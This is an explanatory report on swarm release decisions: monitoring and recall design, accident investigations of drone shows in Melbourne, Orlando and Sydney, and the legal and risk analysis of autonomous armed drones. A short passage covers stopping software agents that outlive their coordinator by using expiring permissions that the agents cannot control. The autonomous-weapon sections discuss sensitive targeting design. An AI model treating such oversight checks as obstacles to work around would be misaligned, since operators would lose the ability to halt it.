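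A swarm monitor also needs signals about the group. It can track cohesion and direction, and count the robots that leave and return. Ashcraft and colleagues' filter already tracks returns by direction, and the same data could help to find a hidden ditch. If robots normally return from 95% of trips, the probability that three out of five sent north would fail to return by chance is about 0.1%. If that happens, the monitor can stop other robots from following them.

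Warnings that people must notice should be active, such as a sound that continues until someone responds, because an operator can easily overlook a changed number on a screen. Sycara describes two experiments in which operators used a team of robots to search for disaster victims and also had to deal with faulty robots. In the first, an alarm panel listing every faulty robot led to faster repairs and earlier detection of victims than having no alerts. A queue that directed the operator to one particular robot helped less than the panel.

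In the second experiment, some faults took longer to fix than others. The panel was again among the best methods for getting robots repaired, but operators who worked from a queue missed fewer victims and had a lower mental workload. The robots worked independently rather than as a swarm, but operators' attention is limited in both cases. An alert should therefore show what has gone wrong and which response the rule requires, and several alerts with the same cause should appear as one. Otherwise, if a gust affects 80 drones, 80 separate alarms could hide the one for a failing battery.

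Delay weakens any response that depends on the operator. In an experiment reported in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), slow communication made people worse at guiding a swarm to targets, and a display that predicted the robots' movements helped remove the effect. The launch check should measure the communication delay. If a message takes five seconds to arrive and drones fly at ten metres per second, they travel 50 metres before receiving it, so an operator alerted to a collision 30 metres ahead cannot prevent it.

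### Losing contact and stopping safely

A drone's stored response to a lost link, such as landing or returning to base, may be safe only in some places. For example, landing is sensible over an empty field but dangerous over a road. Armed drones pose a harder problem because they may attack while out of contact.

Losing contact with only part of a swarm can be harder to handle than losing all of it. Suppose 40 of 100 robots lose the link and return to base. The other 60 may be too few for the task or too far apart to relay messages. The rule should state how many robots must remain in contact for the mission to continue. The operator can test the stored response by cutting the link to a few robots over clear ground and watching what they do.

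Software agents may keep working after the program that coordinates them crashes. One remedy is to give them permissions that expire after ten minutes unless a supervising program renews them. If the supervisor fails, the agents lose access within ten minutes, even if they receive no message to stop. The renewal system has to be outside the agents' control.

"Stop" can mean several things, some of them dangerous. A multi-rotor drone that switches off its motors at 60 metres hits the ground at up to 34 metres per second. One that hovers keeps draining its battery, perhaps in another drone's path. A warehouse robot that stops in a doorway can block people's escape. A group of software agents that halts halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one, with customers using both.

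The designer therefore has to define a safe state for each stage of the mission and a way to reach it. For the database, that might mean finishing the current batch or reversing it before stopping. Hunt and Hauert's floating robots switch themselves off when they fail, which is reasonable because they still float and harbour staff can collect them. A drone that switched itself off in flight would fall. Stopping can also leave agents stuck. In Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues' simulation, the operator couldn't disconnect from a robot during a roll call, because the robots would have stayed frozen.

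Recall also needs enough space and battery power. Suppose one drone can land every ten seconds and the recall begins with five minutes of usable battery left. Only 30 drones can land in time at a single landing area. A swarm with 139 multi-rotors, like the one in the DARPA exercises, would need five such areas or a much earlier recall. In general, with n landing areas, t seconds between landings at each and a battery reserve of B seconds, the number of drones N has to satisfy

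N ≤ nB / t

This leaves out the flight home, which the reserve also has to cover. The operator can calculate this limit before launch, so it belongs among the release conditions. A test with three drones would show that the recall message works, but it would not test a queue of 139.

### What to record

A log lets people reconstruct what the operator and the organisation knew when they released the swarm, and what happened afterwards. Hunt and Hauert recommend a "black box" like an aircraft's flight recorder, which stores recent sensor readings, communications and actions, either on each robot or through an external camera system. For decisions about release, the log needs more:

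| Subject | What to record | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Each reading, with its time, place and instrument | Whether the operator checked the right thing recently enough |
| Limits | The version of the release rule and the margins in force | Whether the reading satisfied the rule at that time |
| Instructions | The software version, settings and checksum of every agent | Whether the swarm was the one that the designer had tested |
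| Warnings | When each one began, who received it and how they responded | Whether anyone had a real chance to intervene |
| Approvals | Who approved the release or an exception, and on what information | Who made the decision and what they knew |
| Contact and recall | Test results, lost links, commands and acknowledgements | Whether the operator could still have stopped the swarm |

All the agents' clocks must agree. If they can differ by two seconds, the log can't show whether a warning came one second before a command or one second after it. The organisation should also copy important entries off the agents during the run, because a log stored only on a robot may be lost if the robot sinks. A robot that switches off after a fault should first send its last readings, if it still can. The organisation should log refused launches too, so that people can tell how often the rule prevents a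 launch.

Some swarms need a record of how they combine information. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an article about drone swarms in Ukraine, Burak Oktenli recommends recording when sensors agreed or disagreed, the probability the system assigned to its conclusion, which evidence influenced it most, and whether the conclusion switched back and forth before settling. The swarm's design determines which records matter most. If every drone acts only when its own threshold is met, each drone's record may be fairly easy to follow. If success depends on enough drones getting through, investigators need a record of the whole group. If the drones follow a leader, the record of its settings and inputs is crucial, because an error in them affects every drone.

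Oktenli also wants the record to be tamper-evident, so that any later change leaves a trace. This protects entries after the system writes them, but it can't show that the original readings were true. An adversary who slowly distorts a swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks could leave a log that looks orderly. The Lieber Institute article therefore treats the integrity of inputs as a separate obligation from the consistency of records.

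A mistake can produce the same result without any adversary. Suppose a crew places its wind sensor behind a van, where it reads five metres per second. The limit is eight, so the supervisor approves the launch, but the wind above the van is twelve. The log contains a valid reading, a satisfied limit and a proper approval, and every entry accurately records what the crew saw, even though the wind exceeded the limit.

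Extra readings help only if their errors are independent, as with software agents that check each other's work. If a false satellite signal shifts a hundred drones by 50 metres, their logged positions may still be perfectly consistent with each other. A camera on the ground would be more useful than another hundred drones using the same signal. An investigator could check the wind sensor against a nearby weather station, or against how far the drones had to tilt to hold their positions. The organisation has to arrange for such evidence before launch and keep it separate from the swarm's own records, so that one fault or intruder can't corrupt both.

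## What investigators found when drone shows went wrong

A failed drone light show can reveal a lot about the decision to release, but nothing about how a self-organising swarm makes choices, because the drones fly programmed paths. Since 2023, shows have failed over a harbour in Melbourne, a lake in Orlando and a bay in Sydney.

### Melbourne: 427 drones lost in the harbour

On the evening of 14 July 2023, the Australian Traffic Network launched 500 drones beside Victoria Harbour, in Melbourne's Docklands, and lost 427 of them in the water. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, reconstructs the accident almost second by second, based partly on a recording of the control computer's screen and microphone.

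Each drone weighed 725 grams and had no sensors to detect its neighbours. The drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and avoided collisions only by each being in its correct position at the correct time. They could do this in winds of up to 8 metres per second, the manufacturer's published limit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:50 | A crew member measures 7 m/s on the ground. |
| 17:59 | The pilot needs to move the show to clear a boat's mast, doesn't know how, and calls a colleague, who doesn't answer. |
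| 18:07 | The colleague calls back, and they spend about ten minutes moving the show. |
| 18:17 | The last ground reading is 7 m/s. The pilot tells the client that the show is good to go. |
| 18:29 | The last checklist item concerns the pilot's confidence. The pilot answers "terrified". |
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command. |
| About 18:30:35 | The wind display reads 9.9 m/s, and 85 drones show errors. |
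| 18:31:11 | The swarm starts moving towards the show area, where the wind reaches 18.5 m/s. |
| 18:31:48 | The pilot orders all the drones to hold position. A first attempt failed because no drones were selected. |
| 18:32:30–18:32:50 | The computer loses contact with almost 400 drones. |
| 18:40 | The last working drone lands. |

The order to hold position failed because, according to the manufacturer's analysis, the motors couldn't provide enough lift in that wind. Most of the drones sank into the harbour while still trying to stay in place. Sending the whole swarm home instead would probably have caused many collisions.

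### Wind on the ground and in the air

The last ground reading was only one metre per second below the limit, and it was 13 minutes old at launch. The company's checklist called for a reading every five minutes in the final half hour, but only "if the pilot has capacity". Gusts had already reached the limit. The ATSB's table of readings includes a momentary gust of 29 knots (15 m/s), but in its summary of the recording, the pilot describes several gusts of 29 km/h (8 m/s).

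The pilot knew that ground readings weren't enough and questioned the conditions at show height. The copilot replied that they only had to get the drones off the ground and over the dock.

The highest wind in the show area was about 2.6 times the last ground reading. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from different moments and the display gave the strongest wind any drone encountered. But if the same ratio held on another evening, the crew could fly only with a ground reading of about 3 m/s or less to keep the wind aloft within the limit. The company's wind plan allowed 7.9 m/s, which the company had raised from 7.2 m/s five weeks before the accident.

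The crew could also have measured the wind better by first sending a single drone up to show height, because the control software calculates wind speed from the tilt and motor speed of drones in flight. The new version of the wind plan included this option, and the ATSB considers it highly likely that a test drone would have met the same conditions as the swarm. The pilot didn't know about the option, although it appeared in an appendix to the event plan, which the pilot had prepared and the copilot had approved. Neither of the checklists that crews normally used mentioned it.

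### Why the crew launched and carried on

The pilot had too much to do. Moving the show took 18 of the last 30 minutes, although the ATSB estimates that someone familiar with the process could have done it in about five. The copilot would normally have dealt with the client and the support crew, but had flown only one show in the previous six months, so the pilot did much of this work. The company's operations manager had recently left, and the pilot had taken over that job as well.

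There was also pressure to launch. The port authority had closed the harbour for 15 minutes for a ten-minute show and, according to the company, had refused to move the slot to a later time, when the forecast was better. The client was waiting for a decision, and the company's new chief executive had travelled to watch. The copilot, who repeatedly said that conditions were suitable, was also the company's chief remote pilot and therefore senior to the person in command. The company had never cancelled a show because of wind.

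After launch, the swarm spent more than half a minute over the launch site while the wind display showed a speed above the limit. Neither crew member knew the display existed. The manufacturer, Damoda, had added it to the top right corner of the screen in a software version the company received in April 2023. No alarm sounded and no warning appeared when the wind exceeded the limit. The company gave its pilots no formal training on the new version, and under its regular proficiency checks a pilot could go up to two years without being tested on it. At least one other pilot at the company knew about the display.

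The crew saw that dozens of drones were out of position, but the software classed these errors as information to monitor. The pilot was supposed to intervene only if a drone kept moving farther from its planned position. Eventually, up to 397 drones reported the same error at once. The software presented this as a problem with each drone, although the wind was the common cause.

### How the ATSB classified its findings

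The ATSB distinguishes factors that contributed to an accident from those that increased risk but did not meet its definition of a contributing factor. It also labels some factors "safety issues", meaning problems in an organisation or system that could affect future operations.

| Category | Findings |
|---|---|
| Contributing factors | The pilot launched close to the wind limit, knowing that conditions were probably worse aloft. The crew didn't send up a test drone. The wind exceeded the drones' capability soon after launch and was more than double the limit in the show area. The crew didn't know about the wind display. The pilot had a high workload and probably felt unusual pressure to launch. |
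| Other factor that increased risk | The show was too high and the exclusion zone too small. |
| Other factors that increased risk, also safety issues | The software had no active wind alert. Pilots had no formal training on the new version. The company's procedures didn't mention the test drone. |

The ATSB did not classify any of the three safety issues as contributing factors. It excluded the missing alert because a useful alert would have had to draw attention to both the unfamiliar display and the excessive wind. Since no such alert existed, the ATSB couldn't determine whether one would have worked. The ATSB also states that its findings should not be read as apportioning blame or liability, so these exclusions don't mean that it blamed the crew and cleared the two companies.

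The company now requires two regulator-approved pilots at every show, limits interruptions before launch, tests the wind with individual drones, and lets the crew stop at several points in the launch sequence. The ATSB also recommended a process to ensure that every pilot understands future software changes, and it still listed that issue as open in May 2026. Damoda added a wind alert in April 2026, nearly three years after the accident. The ATSB said that pop-ups appear at three increasing wind speeds and that the pilot has to acknowledge them. It then closed the wind-alert issue.

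### Orlando: a show in the wrong position

On 21 December 2024, a company called Sky Elements prepared 500 drones for a holiday show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The sky was clear and a nearby airport recorded a wind of 6 knots (3 m/s), so weather was not the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes hurried final preparations. About five drones failed to accept their launch data, so the crew worked on the wireless network. About five minutes before showtime, they found all 500 drones on the network and restarted the whole fleet. Two drones still had faults, so the crew removed them and launched the rest.

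The drones were supposed to rise in even layers but rose unevenly. As they moved towards their first picture, some collided and fell, and one flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). His mother later sued the city and several companies, as News 6's *Mother of boy injured in downtown Orlando holiday drone show sues city* (2025) reports.

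The preliminary report attributed the uneven take-off to two errors: nobody had sent the drones their final flight paths, and the centre of the show was misaligned. The NTSB's final report followed in September 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), it found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show over where the drones stood. The centre was about five metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong paths, and some crossed on the way up.

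WDBO's account lists several other errors:

- The show's heading was wrong by about 7 degrees. The misalignment moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.
- When someone adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. WDBO doesn't say whether the other two were the ones that the crew removed, or what became of the earlier finding about the unsent file.
- Sky Elements had reduced the buffer around its geofence from five metres to one 12 days earlier, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting. Drones could therefore stray four metres farther before the fence took effect.
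- The company had no formal process for a second person to check these settings before launch.

An error of 7 degrees moves a point 150 metres from the centre of rotation by about 18 metres. The crew could have found the error by comparing the programmed position of one distant point with a landmark or a surveyed position.

After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue because he judged this safer than pausing it, given the steps a pause involved and the paths the drones would have to fly. The remaining drones landed without further incident, though that doesn't prove continuing was the safest choice. The incident shows why a crew needs to decide before launch what to do if part of a swarm fails.

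Sky Elements told the NTSB that it now allows more time for preparation, requires the chief pilot or a second-in-command to verify the settings, and gives its pilots more training. The verification requirement responds most directly to the accident, provided that the person verifying checks the settings against the site plan and the site itself. Someone who only confirms that the laptop matches the pilot's notes could repeat the pilot's mistake.

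### Sydney: an unexplained loss of position

On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones fell during a show at the Vivid Sydney festival. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reports that 83 landed in the water around Cockle Bay and six on a boardwalk, with no reported injuries. Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* reports that the six landed on boardwalks and a bridge.

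The operator, Skymagic, blamed an "anomaly" that had made the drones' positions less accurate and triggered their automatic landing procedures. In the statement quoted in Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*, it also maintained that no drone had left the show's safety boundary and that the crew had responded appropriately. Skymagic's account explains why the drones came down, but not what caused the anomaly or whether the crew could have detected it before launch.

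Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* quotes a witness who described drones smashing onto a concrete marina. He said they appeared to be well outside their flying zone and that one fell within metres of people he was with. The two accounts could both be true if the safety boundary extended beyond the flying zone and spectators stood just outside it, but the boundary would then have given them very little protection.

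The places where the six drones landed, and video from fixed cameras, would be better evidence than the drones' own logged positions.

The organisers cancelled the remaining drone shows, and Cove reports that the ATSB opened an investigation. Nobody had published an official finding about the cause when these reports appeared in late May and early June 2026.

### What could have stopped each launch

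| Accident | Condition that was wrong | Who could have seen it | What could have stopped the launch | What could have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Wind at show height | The crew, with a test drone before launch or on the display afterwards | A mandatory test flight and a firm wind limit | An active alert while the swarm was still over the launch site |
| Orlando | The show's position and heading | The pilot, or a second person comparing the settings with the site | An independent check of the settings | A correctly placed geofence and more distance from the crowd |
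| Sydney | Position accuracy, according to the operator | Not established | Not established | More closed ground around the flying zone |

In Melbourne, the pilot noticed the problem and raised it. Having another person read the same instrument on the ground would have added little. The crew needed a measurement from the right height and a rule that made the result binding. The checklist included a question about the pilot's confidence, but the answer "terrified" didn't stop the launch. That answer may have been a joke, but the checklist didn't specify which answers should prevent a launch.

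In Orlando, the pilot apparently didn't know that the settings were wrong, so asking how confident he was probably wouldn't have helped. A stricter wind limit wouldn't have helped either, but a second person with the site plan could have found the error.

Both shows were also changed late. The Melbourne pilot moved the show to clear a mast, and somebody in Orlando adjusted the show's centre. The move in Melbourne didn't cause the collisions, but it took time that the pilot needed to deal with the wind. A release rule could set a deadline for such changes and require the crew to repeat every affected check after any change made after the deadline. If there were no time to repeat the checks, the crew would have to postpone or cancel the show.

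### Safety margins that depended on the same assumptions

In both Melbourne and Orlando, the exclusion zone or geofence depended partly on the condition that had failed.

The Melbourne company calculated its exclusion zone from the drones' height and top speed, assuming the wind stayed within their limit. A show at the maximum permitted height of 120 metres needed a zone 70 metres wide. The pilot raised the show to 126 metres to clear the mast, but the zone was only about 47 to 54 metres wide at a jetty open to the public. The pilot had noticed that the new height exceeded the height limit, but the colleague on the phone was reassured by taller buildings nearby. Only the aviation regulator could approve a flight above that limit.

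The ATSB calculated that containing a drone in wind at twice the limit would have required more than 100 metres, so even a zone that met the rules would have been too small. The excessive wind both made the drones more likely to go astray and made the planned zone inadequate.

In Orlando, the NTSB found that the 7-degree error had placed the geofence itself too close to the audience, so a drone could stay inside the fence and still be over ground that people had expected to be safe. Tying the fence to independently surveyed points would avoid this problem. An error in the show's heading would then move the planned paths across the fence, and the software could reject them before launch.

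A fault in a single drone can also take it beyond the safety margin. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes a show in which one of 540 drones wrongly calculated that it was descending, possibly because a worn motor caused vibrations. It climbed to 196 metres, outside its geofence. Its motors then cut out automatically, and it landed 50 metres beyond a safety area that extended 60 metres around the show.

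The share of drones lost is a poor guide to the harm, and the distance between the drones and the crowd can matter more for public safety. The Melbourne show lost 85% of its drones over a closed harbour, and the ATSB reports no injuries. In Orlando, about 48 drones were affected, roughly a tenth of those launched, and one nearly killed a child.

### What three accidents can't show about frequency

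These shows attracted attention because they went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often drone shows fail. To work that out, we would need a count of all launches, including the uneventful ones. NSW Government's *Vivid Sydney to light up Cockle Bay* announced 22 shows over 11 nights, but because of the cancellation, that figure isn't a complete count of launches. A single festival would also be weak evidence about other operators and places.

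Three cases also cannot show which causes are most common. They involved wind, wrong settings and an unexplained loss of position, and the fourth case, in Britain, involved a probable mechanical fault. A fifth accident could easily add another cause. Many shows may also launch in the wrong conditions and finish without trouble. For example, if Sky Elements used the Orlando laptop for other shows in the preceding 12 days, those shows may have had the wrong geofence buffer without anyone noticing.

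A clean record can make a show seem safer than it is. The Melbourne pilot had flown 32 shows and training flights with this type of drone, apparently without an accident, but a record that short can't rule out a failure rate of about 9%. The flights had also used between 10 and 1,050 drones at a range of sites, so they were even weaker evidence about how safely 500 drones would fly in a strong wind over Victoria Harbour.

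## Releasing armed drones that select their own targets

A drone show's crew keeps people away from the ground underneath, but armed drones go where people are. With some armed drones, a person now picks only a kind of target and an area, and software on the drone picks the particular vehicle, radar or soldier to attack. Diplomats call such a drone an autonomous weapon system, which UN guidance quoted in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) defines as a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention.

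Many large drone attacks don't meet this definition. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched about 100 drones at Russian airbases from wooden containers hidden nearby. According to the Lieber Institute article by Burak Oktenli, each drone reportedly had its own pilot, so a person could decide on each strike. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon instead approves every attack it might make, without knowing which it will make.

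### What a commander can limit in advance

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict how it will behave in a particular environment and the ability to correct it when it fails. The damage it could do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before someone can correct it. A drone that nobody can contact can't be corrected for the rest of its flight, so before launch the commander has to limit the damage it could do. There are six main ways to do this.

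| Limit | What the commander sets | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | A narrow class, such as tanks or active radars | Attacks on civilian objects that resemble the target |
| Area | A boundary, with a margin for navigation errors | Attacks in places that nobody has checked |
| Duration | A time at which the drone stops searching | Attacks based on out-of-date information |
| Number of drones | The number of drones and warheads | More strikes than the commander has considered |
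| Civilian presence | The most civilians expected, and the age of that estimate | Too many chances for the software to make a mistake |
| Means of recall | A tested signal, and a stored response if the signal fails | An attack that continues after the reason for it has gone |

The limits depend on one another. Suppose the software recognises 90% of military lorries and mistakes 2% of civilian lorries for military ones. In an area with 20 military and 10 civilian lorries, it will select on average 18 military lorries and 0.2 civilian ones, so about 1% of its targets will be civilian. In an area with 2 military and 90 civilian lorries, it will select on average 1.8 of each, so half its targets will be civilian. The drone is equally accurate in both places, so a commander needs more than a test report of its accuracy to decide whether to release it.

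Time has a similar effect. If civilian vehicles enter an empty area at random, three an hour on average, the chance that at least one arrives is 39% within ten minutes and more than 99% within two hours. A commander who has seen a clear road can therefore rely on that observation for only a short time.

The number of warheads limits the number of strikes, so ten drones with one warhead each can make at most ten. But Scharre warns that weapons of the same type can share a fault and all fail at once, and that many of them could then attack friendly forces. If one drone misidentifies a farm vehicle as a rocket launcher, the other nine probably will too.

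Jamming can block a recall signal, so a drone that may lose contact needs limits stored on board, such as a timer and a geographic boundary. But an armed drone that lands when its timer runs out leaves a live warhead on the ground, where a civilian may find it.

Tighter limits make an attack more predictable but the drone less useful. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025), a study based mainly on US military documents, describes how armed forces are moving towards looser, less direct command of swarms. They want the swarm to adapt by itself, which is the main reason for using one, but they also want to avoid unexpected behaviour. A swarm that may attack only one kind of radar, in one valley, for ten minutes has little room to adapt or to behave unexpectedly.

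In 2016, Scharre thought armed forces could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in a few situations, such as attacking military vehicles where there are no civilians, if they restricted the time and area tightly enough.

### A Swedish drone and a human-drawn map

A Swedish test in January 2026, which the press reported only in September, came close to those conditions. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a small BAE Systems drone called ALMA flew over a snow-covered test range with software from the Swedish company Scaleout. It detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge.

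In the strike described in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), people defined the mission, set its parameters and pressed the button that started it. According to the headline, the drone also relied on a map drawn by a human. The software chose the target within these limits.

*Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes in its headline a drone that needed "no human input and zero external comms". InternetUA reports that a pilot stood by with an unbroken connection throughout the exercise and never had to step in. These accounts can both be true if the software ran on the drone's own computer and did not use the link. In that case, the test showed that the drone could choose a target without help, but it did so under supervision that might not be available in a war.

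One successful strike is also very weak evidence of reliability. By the earlier calculation for clean trials, it is compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of up to 95%. A ranking by military value also omits part of what a commander has to consider, such as people standing next to the vehicle, and a test range normally has no civilians on it.

Weapons that choose their own targets have existed for decades. According to InternetUA, Israel's Harpy has been in service since the 1990s and can find and attack radar transmitters by itself. Radars are easier to identify than vehicles or soldiers because they emit a signal that few civilian objects share. Identifying vehicles by their appearance is harder, and identifying soldiers is harder still.

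### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the company Aero Center, disclosed that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test near the city of Bakhmut. He said quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area (InternetUA, *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, 2026, drawing on reports in Ars Technica and New Scientist). *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the test involved ten drones and killed at least two people.

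Nearly all of this comes from the manufacturer. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about the test at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy and said it had gone no further than a test. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) also presents the deaths as the manufacturer's claim. A company that sells drones has a commercial interest in such a story, although this one could also harm its reputation.

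InternetUA reports that piloted drones inspected the area after the attack and found "a couple" of dead soldiers, from which people inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. On an active front, artillery or another drone could have killed them instead. Pictures of the same ground just before the attack would make that inference much stronger.

The date is also uncertain. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник*, says the test took place about two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. He adds that the drones lost contact with their operator when they entered the area.

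Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the ten drones a swarm, but they are one in the sense used here only if they coordinated. InternetUA's account describes several drones searching the same area and doesn't mention coordination. A Ukrainian commander quoted there said his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a single small, winged Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a news agency report that draws on The New York Times, reports that the drone was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and that its wreckage killed the civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at the station, but it failed to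 clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

The claim that artificial intelligence chose the target comes from Ukraine, one party to the war. Its military and investigators examined the wreckage from this attack and several others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI select the final target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that the forensic analysis found a commercially available Nvidia chip that steered the drone, and found no link to a human operator. Those physical findings are easier to check than the conclusion that AI selected the target.

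| | Bakhmut | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Ten quadcopters | One small winged drone |
| What people chose | An area at the front | Fuel tanks at a petrol station |
| Reported deaths | At least two Russian soldiers | Three civilians |
| Who says that AI chose the target | The manufacturer | Ukraine's military and investigators |
| Main uncertainty | Whether these drones killed the soldiers | What the software chose, and why the drone hit the building |

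Even if the Ukrainian findings are correct, the deaths in Zaporizhzhia may have had little to do with autonomous target selection. In both accounts, the drone hit a building on the way, which a piloted drone can also do. Even a perfect flight would have been dangerous, because an explosion among propane tanks at a city petrol station endangers everyone nearby. The people who chose that target and place had already created most of the danger.

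### Three ways to turn readings into an attack

Long before launch, a swarm's designers choose the rule that combines the drones' readings into a decision to attack. Oktenli's Lieber Institute article describes three such rules, with examples from the war in Ukraine. The examples show how forces organise an attack, and several involved human pilots.

Under one rule, a small group attacks only when each member has met its own threshold for identifying the target. Oktenli's example is the small Ukrainian drone teams from early in the war, in which people explicitly confirmed targets and somebody recorded the confirmation. The human decision then comes just before the attack, but if software confirms the targets, it comes earlier, when someone sets the thresholds.

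This rule guards best against false targets. Suppose each of three drones recognises a real target 90% of the time and mistakes a harmless object for one 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will recognise a real target 73% of the time and mistake a harmless object for one once in 8,000 cases. If they run the same software and see the object from the same side, the rate of shared mistakes could be as high as one in 20.

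A commander who launches a large group of drones expects to lose many of them, and the attack succeeds if enough get through. The human decision is whether to launch the whole group, and no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful. Planning for these losses also tends to produce more strikes than the commander needs. If an attack needs five hits and each of 30 drones has a 30% chance of getting through, it succeeds 97% of the time, but nine drones get through on average. Unless the surplus drones can break off, the commander has to consider the civilian harm from all the strikes that might occur.

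In a swarm with **one leader**, a lead drone chooses the target and the others follow. Analysts have often described Russian long-range strike packages this way. The human decision is easy to trace to whoever set the leader's parameters, but that person also has to understand what the followers will do. If the leader is wrong 5% of the time and nine drones follow it, all ten have a 5% chance of attacking the wrong target together. Ten drones that chose independently with the same error rate would make the same number of wrong attacks on average, but they would almost never all be wrong at once.

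Oktenli concludes that choosing between these rules is a legal decision as well as an engineering one, because if the design never required a human decision, a commander can't find one afterwards.

### What the law of war requires

International humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, binds a commander who releases a swarm just as it does one who orders artillery fire. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and most of them also bind states that have not joined that treaty, as customary law.

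Distinction means a force may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. It may not attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A drone that attacks any target in an area leaves this judgement entirely to whoever picked the area. The release can be lawful only if that person had good grounds to believe that everyone in the area would remain a lawful target until the drones stopped.

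Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no agreed scale for comparing the two, and the judgment depends on what the commander could expect beforehand, not on the result alone. A commander who sends a drone against fuel tanks has to ask first whether the tanks are a military objective, and then who is likely to be near them.

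Precautions are the duties of care that apply before and during an attack. Those who plan it must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means that reduce harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one. Nobody can cancel an attack by an artillery shell in flight or a drone that is out of contact, but the shell reaches a chosen point within a minute or two, while the drone may search for an hour and find something nobody expected. This is the strongest legal reason to keep the drone's search short.

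Before release, Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to review whether using a new weapon would break the law. Oktenli wants the reviewer to be able to identify, before the swarm flies, where a person makes a judgement in each of its modes. The review covers a weapon's normal uses, so it can't establish that the area of a particular attack is free of civilians.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

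A state answers for what its armed forces do, including with autonomous weapons. State responsibility requires a breach of the law, but generally doesn't require proof that a particular soldier intended it. A responsible state may have to pay reparations. If a drone kills civilians even though everyone took the feasible precautions and expected no excessive harm, the state may not have broken any rule.

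Convicting a person is harder. Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires that the accused acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, this means they meant to cause it or knew it would occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowing that it might occur is not usually enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required less in the Galić case (2003), accepting recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians.

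Suppose each release of a weapon carries a known 5% risk of killing a civilian. A commander who orders one release doesn't know that a civilian will die. A commander who orders 60 can be about 95% sure that at least one will, but may still not know that any particular attack will kill a civilian. Article 30 doesn't specify whether knowledge about the series would count.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders are liable for crimes they did not order if forces under their effective control committed them, and the commanders knew or should have known and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone can't commit one. It would cover a general who does nothing about officers who release drones into crowded towns. If a drone goes wrong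 and no person had criminal intent, there may be no crime for the general to answer for.

### Whether existing law is enough

The legal scholar Michael Schmitt defended the existing law in a 2013 article. In Castellanos-Jankiewicz's summary, Schmitt holds that operators who deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible for what follows, including the assessments that precautions require. People still choose the weapon, the place and the time, and the law can judge those choices.

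Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that this no longer works when the drone is out of contact. Once an enemy jams the link, only what people did before launch can matter for liability. At that point they have not seen the target, and the software has learned to recognise a category, not the particular object it will hit. Of the Zaporizhzhia strike he writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face prosecution. It may also be impossible to find out afterwards what the drone detected.

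The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about duties and the other is mostly about criminal convictions. A commander can have a clear duty to check an area before releasing the drones, and prosecutors may still be unable to prove the intent that a war crime requires. The remaining options are then state responsibility and military discipline. If those also fail, the result may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

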